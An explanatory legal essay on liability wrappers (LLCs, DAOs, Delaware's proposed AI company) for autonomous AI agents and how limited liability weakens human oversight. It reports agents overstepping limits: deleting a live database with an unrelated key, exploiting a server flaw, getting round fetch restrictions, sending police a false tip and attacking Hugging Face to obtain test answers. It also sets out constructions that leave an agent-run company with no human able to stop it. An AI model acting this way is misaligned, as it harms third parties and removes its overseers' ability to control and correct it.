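# Liability wrappers for autonomous AI agents and their effect on human oversight

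## What is a liability wrapper, and who answers for an AI agent without one?

A liability wrapper is a company or similar legal entity through which an AI agent holds assets, makes contracts and faces lawsuits, while the people behind it can lose only what they put in. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making payments or signing contracts, without a human approving each step. The developer built the model, and the deployer put the agent to use. They may be the same firm, or the deployer may be one person with a subscription.

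Liability wrappers attract interest because a company can own a bank account or sign a lease, which software cannot do. In 2026, draft bills in Delaware and Argentina proposed companies designed for AI agents to run. The worry is that people who can lose only a small stake may not oversee the agents very closely. Oversight here means humans monitoring, restricting, correcting and stopping an AI agent.

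### Companies, members and limited liability

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Humans and companies are both legal persons, although theorists disagree about what a company's personhood amounts to.

According to Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, a company in late antiquity and the Middle Ages generally had no legal existence apart from its owners, so a plaintiff who won a lawsuit against the company could go after everything the owners had. People therefore invested only in businesses they could control closely, which meant that companies rarely had more than a handful of owners and struggled to pay for anything that needed a lot of capital. Colonial expansion and then the Industrial Revolution made this a serious obstacle. The modern corporation solved this problem by combining legal personhood with limited liability,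 the rule that owners of an entity are not personally liable for its debts merely because they own it.

Scherer calls this account oversimplified, but part of it is important for AI agents. Under the old rule, owners insisted on control because they could lose everything. Limited liability let people invest in a business without watching it.

Small businesses in the United States usually organize as limited liability companies, or LLCs. An LLC's owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a private operating agreement. Suppose a member puts $20,000 into an LLC, and the LLC's AI agent does $500,000 of damage to a stranger while buying and selling online. The stranger can sue the LLC and collect the $20,000, plus whatever the agent has earned, but normally can't reach the member's house or savings. However, a court can hold members personally liable for the LLC's debts, which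 is called veil piercing, and members remain liable for their own wrongful acts.

People often confuse this with what company lawyers call entity shielding, a separate protection that works in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent does no harm, but the member runs up private debts and cannot pay them. The member's creditors cannot simply take the money in the LLC's account. Usually the most they can get is a court order redirecting to them any payments the LLC makes to that member. The money inside the LLC stays there, available first to the LLC's own creditors.

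The law can grant entity shielding without limited liability, as it roughly does in an ordinary partnership. The partners are personally liable for the firm's debts, but a partner's private creditors cannot seize the firm's property. A legislature could likewise give an AI agent a ring-fenced fund that the parties it trades with could rely on, without capping what the deployer owes once the fund runs out. Much of a wrapper's convenience (the bank account, the name on the contract, the money protected from the owner's bankruptcy) comes from personhood and entity shielding. The threat to oversight comes mainly from limited liability, so these conveniences do not by themselves justify capping the deployer's liability.

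### Who answers when there is no wrapper

An AI agent is not a legal person. It owns nothing and cannot be sued, so anyone it harms has to seek compensation from its deployer or developer.

Defendants have tried to shift responsibility to the software itself. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline then refused to give it. Before a civil tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024, as Desai and Riedl (2026) recount in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, as Srinivasan (2026) explains. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission,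 the US consumer protection agency, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*.

Even when a defendant loses an excuse, the claimant still needs a legal ground for making a particular deployer or developer pay.

The most direct ground for holding a deployer liable is its own negligence. The claimant has to show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's unpredictability does not by itself excuse the deployer. AI systems do produce outcomes that their developers or deployers cannot fully anticipate, as *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes, but courts require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. Published incidents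 have shown deployed agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so a deployer ought to know that agents do this, which makes the unpredictability part of the foreseeable risk. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way of revoking it. They rely mostly on Australian and English cases, which an American court need not follow, though they also cite the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law.

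They seem to be right about foreseeability, and each new incident strengthens their case. Causation is harder to prove, since a claimant also has to show that some reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. A policy brief from interface, a European technology policy think tank, counts this as a separate difficulty because nobody can say with confidence what the agent would have done under different restrictions.

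Under US product liability law, a company is in most cases strictly liable for harm from a defective product that it designed, manufactured or sold, which means the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless. Scherer's impression in 2016, from conversations with other lawyers, was that courts would apply these rules to AI. Scherer thought this would be a problem for systems that keep learning after they are sold, because their makers can no longer control how they behave and would respond to strict liability by limiting how much they can learn. Scherer thought this might eventually justify making AI systems separate legal entities, with corporation-style limited liability for their designers, manufacturers and owners.

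The European Union's new Product Liability Directive classes AI and other software as products, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to the online legal tracker *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. Blycha and colleagues point out that a court deciding whether a product is defective under the directive must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. In the United States, it is still unsettled whether an AI model is a product or a service, and strict product liability does not ordinarily cover services.

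When an agent makes a deal, contract law governs any dispute over it. If a consumer's agent buys the wrong item, or too many of the right one, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* says that whether the purchase binds the consumer will likely depend on how much authority the consumer delegated, whether the consumer's setup and use of the agent gave outsiders reason to rely on it, and what confirmations the agent's workflow included. It also says the law has not yet settled whether a consumer agrees to a website's terms of use when the agent accepts them and the consumer never sees them.

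Even a claimant with a good legal ground may not know whom to bring a claim against. In late April 2026, by Brinsa's account, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and, while looking for a fix, came across a key to PocketOS's cloud account in a file that had nothing to do with the task. With that key it deleted the volume where the live customer database was stored. Anthropic built the model, Cursor built the tool, PocketOS set it to work within reach of the key, and the cloud provider's system accepted the key. The interface brief calls this the "many hands" problem.

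Legislators could resolve some of this by making one party strictly liable. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an August 2026 Axios article, describes a core dispute over whether to impose strict liability or liability only for failing to take reasonable precautions. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for deployers as an open question, and warn that without a practical way to manage and insure the exposure, it would deter people from using agents at all.

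### Is an AI agent like an employee?

Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of one's relation to the wrongdoer. If a delivery driver on the job carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer pays, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. Applying the rule to AI agents by analogy would make deployers pay for harm their agents cause, without the victim having to prove any fault in the deployer's supervision. This approach is attractive, but lawyers disagree about whether the analogy holds.

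The relevant law is the law of agency. In the standard American definition, which Desai and Riedl quote from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, one person (the principal) assents to another person (the agent) acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Both parties are persons in this definition, but some scholars would extend it. Jonathan Zittrain has called on lawyers to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal sense when they talk about software. Samir Chopra and Laurence White concluded in 2011 that the law would have to accept personhood for software agents as these grew more independent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and then ask which humans should be responsible for using it.

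Desai and Riedl, who summarize these positions critically, think it is a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one. In computer science, an agent is a tool that extends what its user can do, whereas in law an agent extends the principal's legal personality, and the law controls human agents through incentives and penalties designed for humans. Noam Kolt is more sympathetic to using agency law to think about AI, but he also finds that its mechanisms have no simple counterparts for software. Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering for remedies. One remedy is the API, the interface through which one program makes requests of another, because whoever runs the interface can decide which requests to accept. They also want developers to train models on the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals.

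They also fear that if lawyers get used to calling software an agent in the legal sense, legal personhood and liability shields for software may follow, which would erode accountability. They cite Air Canada, which in effect argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives".

The Air Canada case is weaker support than it looks, because agency law generally makes a business answerable for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. The airline would probably have lost even if the tribunal had treated its chatbot as an agent. There is little other case law. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent, but the supposed agent was the vendor, a company that was already a legal person.

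A more awkward problem for victims using the employment analogy is that an employer usually escapes vicarious liability when the employee was on a private errand. Misaligned conduct is action by an AI agent that its developer and deployer did not intend and would not have approved. A deployer's lawyer could argue that such conduct is the agent's private errand. How well this argument would work depends on what misaligned agents do.

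### What misaligned conduct looks like

A useful set of examples comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on October 9. In these cases its Claude models had

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server,
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website,
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or
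- used link-shortening services to get past limits on the tool that fetched web pages for them.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot complete the task as given, it finds a way around the obstacle instead of stopping.

In one case, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings, and filled in the form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site gave no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give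 out personal data, or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible, added a validation step for future tests, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

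The model was doing its assigned job, badly and dishonestly, so it does not look much like an employee on a private errand. The same holds for some more serious incidents. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported in August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken containment and hacked other companies. In a September assessment of its own cases, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but found that the models had always been trying to solve the exercises they were given. If that pattern is typical, a court that accepted the analogy with employees would have good reason to hold the deployer liable. The facts in Philadelphia would also fit an ordinary negligence claim if anyone had suffered a loss worth suing over, because the instructions had a gap and the monitoring took ten weeks to catch the problem.

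It was otherwise an easy case, because Anthropic was both developer and deployer, could have paid any plausible damages, and came forward. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Had the company kept quiet, the tip would have been just another spam message to the police, and they would have had no reason to ask who sent it.

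A larger test of the baseline is under way in California, where the state's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The state is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under unfair competition law and for public nuisance. It asks for court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.

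The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents to the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of thwarting the investigation by withholding details. So the attorney general says it has had trouble learning what the agents did, even with subpoena power and a famous defendant.

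Some writers see gaps in existing law. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks it can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but finds harder questions where delegation turns into loss of control. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, especially for model developers. These gaps matter more if lawsuits are the main safeguard, as the White House wants, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

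If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a liability wrapper, such as an LLC with $20,000 in its account, the LLC would pay the victim until the money ran out. After that, the victim would again have to look for negligence by a deployer or a defect in a developer's product. A registered company might be easier to trace than whoever is behind an anonymous web form, or it might be a name on a register with no identifiable human behind it. The people best placed to stop the agent might also have less reason to watch it, because they could lose no more than their stake. A wrapper could therefore improve compensation, traceability or oversight while making another of them worse. For instance, it could make an agent easier to sue and its owner less careful.

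## Can an AI agent already act through an LLC or a DAO?

Anyone in the United States can form an LLC, become its only member and let an AI agent run it. The agent can choose suppliers, set prices and make payments in the company's name. The member keeps the power to overrule the agent or close the company, but LLC law does not require the member to use that power or even monitor the agent.

Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether the member could also withdraw, leaving no human with authority inside the company. Even an owner who rarely watches the agent can stop it, but a company without owners has nobody responsible for doing so.

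### How an LLC could lose its last member

The idea comes from *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014). Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, noticed that Bitcoin let software receive payments and pay bills without a bank account. A program could, for example, run a network of vending machines by paying people in bitcoin to install and restock them. Because the program could not own the machines or sue a supplier, Bayern proposed putting it in control of an LLC.

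Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, breaks the construction into four steps:

1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines the software runs on and any intellectual property rights in it.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

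The LLC still exists after this and can own property, make contracts and sue. Its operating agreement still requires it to follow the software, and no member is left to change the agreement. Bayern claims that the software gets a close substitute for legal personhood by controlling the LLC, which is a legal person. He does not claim that the software itself becomes a legal person or acquires constitutional rights.

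An operating agreement that defers to software has some precedent. Some businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail, and courts will enforce the result if the agreement makes it binding. Bayern's main condition is that a court must be able to verify what the software decided. Work by another legal scholar, Lauren Scholz, suggests that a completely open-ended deferral to software might be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that the founder can make this one as definite as necessary. Today's AI agents may respond differently to the same request on different occasions, so the agreement would probably have to refer to a log of the agent's decisions.

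The founder's departure is the controversial part. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA). Under its section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. However, RULLCA lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change (section 110(c) in the 2006 text, section 105(c) after later revisions), and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Bayern concludes that the founder can write an agreement under which the LLC continues indefinitely with no members. In 2014 he conceded that the omission might be an oversight. The official comment to the 2013 revision makes that harder to believe, because it describes every ground for dissolution in section 701 as a default rule, except dissolution by a court or the state.

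Bayern also relies on provisions in individual states:

| State | Provision |
| --- | --- |
| Virginia | An LLC can begin with no members, and there is no default deadline for adding one after the last member leaves |
| Minnesota | The 90-day limit on having no members applies only once a first member has joined |
| North Carolina | The articles of organization need not identify any initial members; an older version required at least one |
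| New York | An LLC can survive the loss of its last member for 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides |

Most of these provisions have an ordinary purpose. Lawyers form "shelf" LLCs in advance and add members when a client needs one, and a family's LLC may go without members for a few weeks between a parent's death and the children taking over. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* makes the New York provision sound more helpful than it is. The 180 days are a grace period in which the last member's legal representative can agree to continue the company and bring in a new member. A founder who set the period at a thousand years would be asking a court to let the company go without members indefinitely, even though the period is meant for finding a new one.

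Bayern describes other ways to get nearly the same result if courts insist that an LLC must have members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Each LLC would have the member the statute requires, with no human in either. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a nominal sum to become members, under an agreement that nothing changes unless 990 of them approve, and pay 20 of them a little more to promise always to vote no. More simply, four people who support the project could require unanimity for any interference with the software and sign contracts not to interfere. In these last two versions, the company's human owners could truthfully tell a court that they had no power to supervise the agent.

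Only one state has to allow this, because under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs how it is run internally, and other states generally accept the result. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, also describes variants for German, Swiss and English law.

### Would a court accept it?

Scherer is Bayern's most persistent critic. *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018) argues that LLC law does not already give AI systems a separate legal status, though two years earlier Scherer had thought they might eventually need one. By Bayern's account, the argument starts from definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading, an LLC that loses its last member stops being an LLC. RULLCA likewise assumes that either members or managers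 run the company.

Bayern replies that definitions are not rules about when a company ends. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute expressly covers LLCs that have no members. RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so an LLC with no members technically counts as member-managed. A dissolved LLC also survives while someone winds it up by selling its property and paying its debts. This can take years, and Bayern thinks software could control that process too.

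Bayern has the stronger argument about the text of RULLCA, but he is less convincing about what legislatures intended. They tolerated an empty shell that was expected to get an owner, which is weak evidence that they would tolerate an operating business that will never have one. Control over the winding up is also of little use, since a company at that stage is supposed to be closing down.

Scherer also objects that courts would refuse to read the statutes in a way that produces an absurd result. Bayern answers with a hypothetical in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors learn that a robot controls the LLC and sue. Bayern asks what wrong they have suffered and what remedy a court should order, since it could hardly return the house to the seller and also let the seller keep the money. He adds that lawyers once found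 one-person companies strange, and that courts would struggle to distinguish a forbidden autonomous company from an ordinary one whose single member always approves what the software does.

The robot in this story has done nobody any harm, but a court is more likely to encounter such a company after its agent has caused a serious loss and the company has run out of money. The victim could then sue the founder for carelessly releasing an agent that nobody had the power to stop. The judge could decide that claim without dissolving the LLC or ruling on whether an LLC can exist with no members. Bayern noted in 2014 that an LLC would not shield software developers from liability for their own wrongful acts, so he thought a selfish developer might see little reason to set one up. He suggested that future LLC statutes might shield developers from liability for what their software does, to encourage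 them to use LLCs. This would get more agents into registered companies, but it would also take away one of the developers' reasons to be careful.

No court appears to have ruled on an LLC that has no members and is controlled by software. Founders have little reason to test the idea, because an LLC with one inattentive member is legal throughout the United States. Outsiders may never learn that an LLC has no members, because LLCs do not have to publish their operating agreements. Laws against AI personhood might not cover Bayern's construction, because it relies on the LLC's legal personhood and does not require anyone to recognize the AI as a person. In *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, Scott Caravello counts three successful US measures against AI personhood, including Idaho's.

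Bayern points out that such a company would remain subject to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state. These controls are all external and mostly operate after something has gone wrong. RULLCA also lets a court dissolve an LLC for illegal conduct, and no operating agreement can remove this rule, but a member has to apply for the dissolution, so nobody can do so if the LLC has no members.

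### LoPucki's warning

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) is the most alarmed response to Bayern. Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, doubted that the statutes allow LLCs with no members but agreed that two LLCs could own each other. He also thought that the problem went well beyond LLCs, although the usual view, which appears in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, is that only humans can manage a corporation. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, a board of directors manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the company's own certificate. LoPucki tested this exception by forming a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate said that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. The state issued the charter, but the filing office's acceptance of the document doesn't establish that a court would uphold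 the arrangement.

LoPucki calls a company an algorithmic entity if software makes its decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the software. Most companies run by AI agents in 2026 would not meet this definition, because their agents use models hosted by a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which can change the model or cut off access. An LLC would come much closer to meeting it if its agent used a model with downloadable weights and ran on a server the LLC rents.

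Software with no company can already do a lot of damage, for instance by encrypting people's files and demanding a ransom in bitcoin. But in LoPucki's view it could not easily spend the ransom in the legitimate economy, where it would need an identity to lease a building, open a bank account or sue. It could make up a human identity, but this is a crime and other people may detect it. A company gives it a lawful and familiar identity, and people are used to companies acting through employees and lawyers who change over time.

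Bayern argued that companies without humans add little risk, since software can already do these things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki thinks the person makes a difference, for three reasons. Almost any human would refuse to do some things that software might do in pursuit of its goal. Software also can't go to prison or lose friends, as a human can. Finally, software can copy itself into new companies in several countries within hours, whereas a human would have to recruit other people or be the obvious link between the companies.

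He also expects people to set up such companies partly to avoid liability. A founder could give the software a general goal, such as making money, and let it work out how. If the software then arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it, although a lesser charge of recklessness might succeed. In one version LoPucki describes, the founder is itself a company that gives up its rights in the new entity and then dissolves, which would protect the founder from liability for failing to exercise control afterwards. The founder could still receive the profits by instructing the software to send it any spare money.

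This probably would not work as well as LoPucki fears for a founder whom the victim can find, because deliberately removing every means of stopping an agent is good evidence of negligence. Dissolving the company that set things up may make the founder harder to find, but it does not undo what the founder did.

LoPucki had little hope that legislatures would fix the problem. Bayern had said they could easily amend the LLC acts. LoPucki answered that governments compete to sell company charters, that more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005 came from selling them, and that a founder who disliked one state's rules could simply buy a company from another. Effective control would, he thought, require

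- direct regulation of advanced AI,
- a ban on companies controlled by software,
- disclosure of every company's real owners, and
- international cooperation to trace money in real time.

His article now seems overconfident in calling algorithmic entities inevitable and in suggesting that human survival may depend on company law. His prediction about competition has held up better, given the bills in Delaware and Argentina.

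The argument between Bayern and LoPucki matters more immediately for companies that have owners, because LoPucki's three reasons depend on a human who knows what the software is doing and might object. If the sole member of an LLC never looks at what the agent does, the member's conscience and fear of prison do not restrain the agent. The company then differs from LoPucki's algorithmic entity only in that someone could step in after learning of a problem. That is still valuable, particularly if the agent is misaligned and the member would want to stop it, but only if the member finds out in time.

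### DAOs that had no wrapper

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group or fund governed partly by code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Holders of the DAO's tokens usually vote on proposals, and blockchain programs called smart contracts carry out some of the decisions, such as paying money out of a common fund. An AI agent can hold tokens and vote with them, which the forum post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* describes as a kind of "legal personality by proxy" for AI.

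In American law, two or more people who carry on a business together for profit, as co-owners, form a general partnership even if they never meant to, and each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. Reyes and Hurt (2025), in *The Contractarian Joint Venture*, call this "default partnership risk". Many early DAOs never registered as legal entities, and some of their participants overlooked this risk, believing that not registering put them beyond the reach of the law. Three federal cases in California show how the risk materialized for DAOs.

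In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, took action against a service for making leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. A company called bZeroX had run the service without the required registration. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a DAO, hoping, according to the CFTC, to put the service out of regulators' reach. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and the two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO the same day. The DAO had no address, so the CFTC delivered the court papers through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge later had the CFTC also serve Bean and Kistner, since they held tokens. He then ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which can be sued under California law. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO,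 and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

That judgment was against the DAO, not individual token holders. But in the settlement, the CFTC had treated Bean and Kistner as personally liable for the DAO's violations because they were members of the association. It counted everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member. CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from this approach and warned that it would discourage people from voting.

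*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* arose from the same service. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million, and users who lost money sued for negligence. In March 2023 the court refused to dismiss the claims against the two founders and two investment firms. It held that the users had plausibly alleged that holders of governance tokens formed a general partnership, which would make each holder liable for the whole loss.

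Lido, the DAO sued in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, lets people earn rewards on ether, a cryptocurrency, by pooling it to help run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money on them, and claimed that Lido had sold them illegally without registering them as securities. In November 2024 the court held that Lido could be a general partnership on the facts Samuels alleged. It let the case go ahead against three large investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because Samuels had alleged that they took part in governing Lido. It dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because he had not alleged enough about its involvement.

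These rulings are less firm than they sound, because nobody argued the DAO's side at the end of the Ooki case, and in the other two cases the courts decided only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would be enough to support their claims. Even so, a group that runs an AI agent together for profit without forming a company would be taking a serious risk, because one member might have to pay for everything the agent did.

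A wrapper might also improve oversight in groups whose members would otherwise stay silent for fear of liability. In the Ooki and Lido cases, investors who voted on what the software should do risked personal liability, and those who bought tokens and ignored the votes were safer. A token holder who wanted to stop a dangerous change to the code would have had to take part in governing the DAO, which increased this risk, but limited liability removes that added risk.

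### The wrappers built for DAOs

A DAO could avoid partnership liability by organizing as an ordinary LLC, and some did. Vermont also had a type of LLC for businesses that use blockchain technology in their governance. In 2021, Wyoming added a supplement to its LLC act that lets a DAO register as an LLC. As enacted, the law let founders choose whether the members or smart contracts would manage the DAO, and it called a DAO managed by smart contracts "algorithmically managed". An algorithmically managed DAO could form only if someone could update its smart contracts, and any DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year would dissolve.

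While the bill was pending, metalex and Abualy argued in *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster* that it rested on basic misunderstandings of corporate and contract law. One of them had helped found a DAO for venture investing as a Delaware LLC, so they had reason to think existing law was adequate. The rule about updating smart contracts is still useful for AI agents, because it ensures that the code can be corrected, and Bayern's construction has no equivalent. But the rule doesn't require anyone to check whether a correction is needed.

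The Marshall Islands, which already sold company registrations to foreign shipowners, passed its own DAO law in 2022. The law is also built on the LLC and lets smart contracts manage the organization. Founders anywhere in the world can register a for-profit or nonprofit DAO, but people with a large share of the voting power must identify themselves.

In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, a legal form for groups poorly suited to an LLC. It must have at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It can run a business and pay members reasonable amounts for their work, but it cannot pay dividends. Unlike with an LLC, members can form one without filing formation papers, which suits a large and changing group of token holders.

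All three wrappers would have protected passive members from the kind of liability that the California plaintiffs claimed, but none makes the software an owner. Someone who wants to deploy a single AI agent could not use the 2024 association, because it needs 100 members. They could use the 2021 Wyoming law or the Marshall Islands law, but either would offer them little that an ordinary LLC does not.

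### Businesses run by AI agents in 2026

The best-known business run by an AI agent is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude models. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive, choosing the stock and setting the prices. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large unnecessary orders.

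Luna manages the shop but does not own it. Founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson run Andon Labs, a company that studies how autonomous AI behaves in the real world. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that they signed the lease before giving Luna its instructions. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs. So the shop appears to be a project of an ordinary company whose human owners have put software in a manager's job. If a shelf fell on a customer, the customer would sue Andon Labs. The founders would have the usual protection of limited liability, and Luna's position as manager would not add to it.

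Luna does not have final authority either. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it meets a constraint such as a broken tool or a strategic uncertainty. This kind of oversight depends heavily on the agent recognizing when it needs help.

The arrangement was tested in August 2026, when news outlets reported that an AI had fired a human for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna repeatedly warned the worker and then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. *When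 Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (KQED, 2026) describes advocates' alarm about "robo-bosses", but Andon Labs was the legal employer, and its staff made the final decision.

This is closer supervision than most businesses run by agents are likely to get. Andon Labs set up the shop to study what Luna does, and a scandal would hurt the company far more than losing $100,000. A deployer who wanted only the profits could use the same legal structure and would have less reason to review a dismissal. The startup ClawBank has promoted an agent called Manfred as having its own company, but there is no solid reporting on who owns that company.

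## What would the Delaware and Argentine bills allow?

The Delaware and Argentine bills would go beyond existing law, which already let Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a shop. Delaware's bill would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which has an AI agent as its manager and a single owner with a special liability shield. Argentina's would create automated companies and make shareholders optional.

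Neither bill is law. Delaware's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) is a 36-page draft dated June 2. No legislator had introduced it by November 19, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Argentina's bill was before a Senate committee in August.

### Why Delaware wants companies run by AI

A Delaware committee spent a year studying how businesses use AI and proposed the legislation in June 2026. Governor Matt Meyer had already shown interest. When the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X in April that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware.

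In July, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, argued publicly that agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them, and that prohibition would fail (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). They say a legal entity would give victims a defined target for their claims and make the agent's conduct traceable. If the United States does not provide one, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee, added that agents are already making transactions with no clear party accountable when things go wrong.

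Callahan exaggerates the gap, since deployers can already be liable for their own negligence and courts have not let them blame the software. An AIC would give victims another defendant but limit what they could collect from its owner. The argument about going offshore is also weaker than it seems, because people who want to escape the courts are unlikely to apply for a program that audits them. The AICs in Delaware's test would therefore probably have more careful owners than AI-run companies in general, and good results would be hard to generalize to other companies.

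Delaware also wants the revenue. Companies registered there pay the state more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 10,000 of them would bring in only $10 million a year. The financial benefit therefore depends on AICs becoming a permanent and popular form, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes will happen if the test goes well. LoPucki predicted this competition for company charters.

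### One owner and one AI manager

An AIC has exactly one member, whose name appears on the certificate that creates the company. The member designates an AI agent as manager to run the business. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do, though the draft excludes banking.

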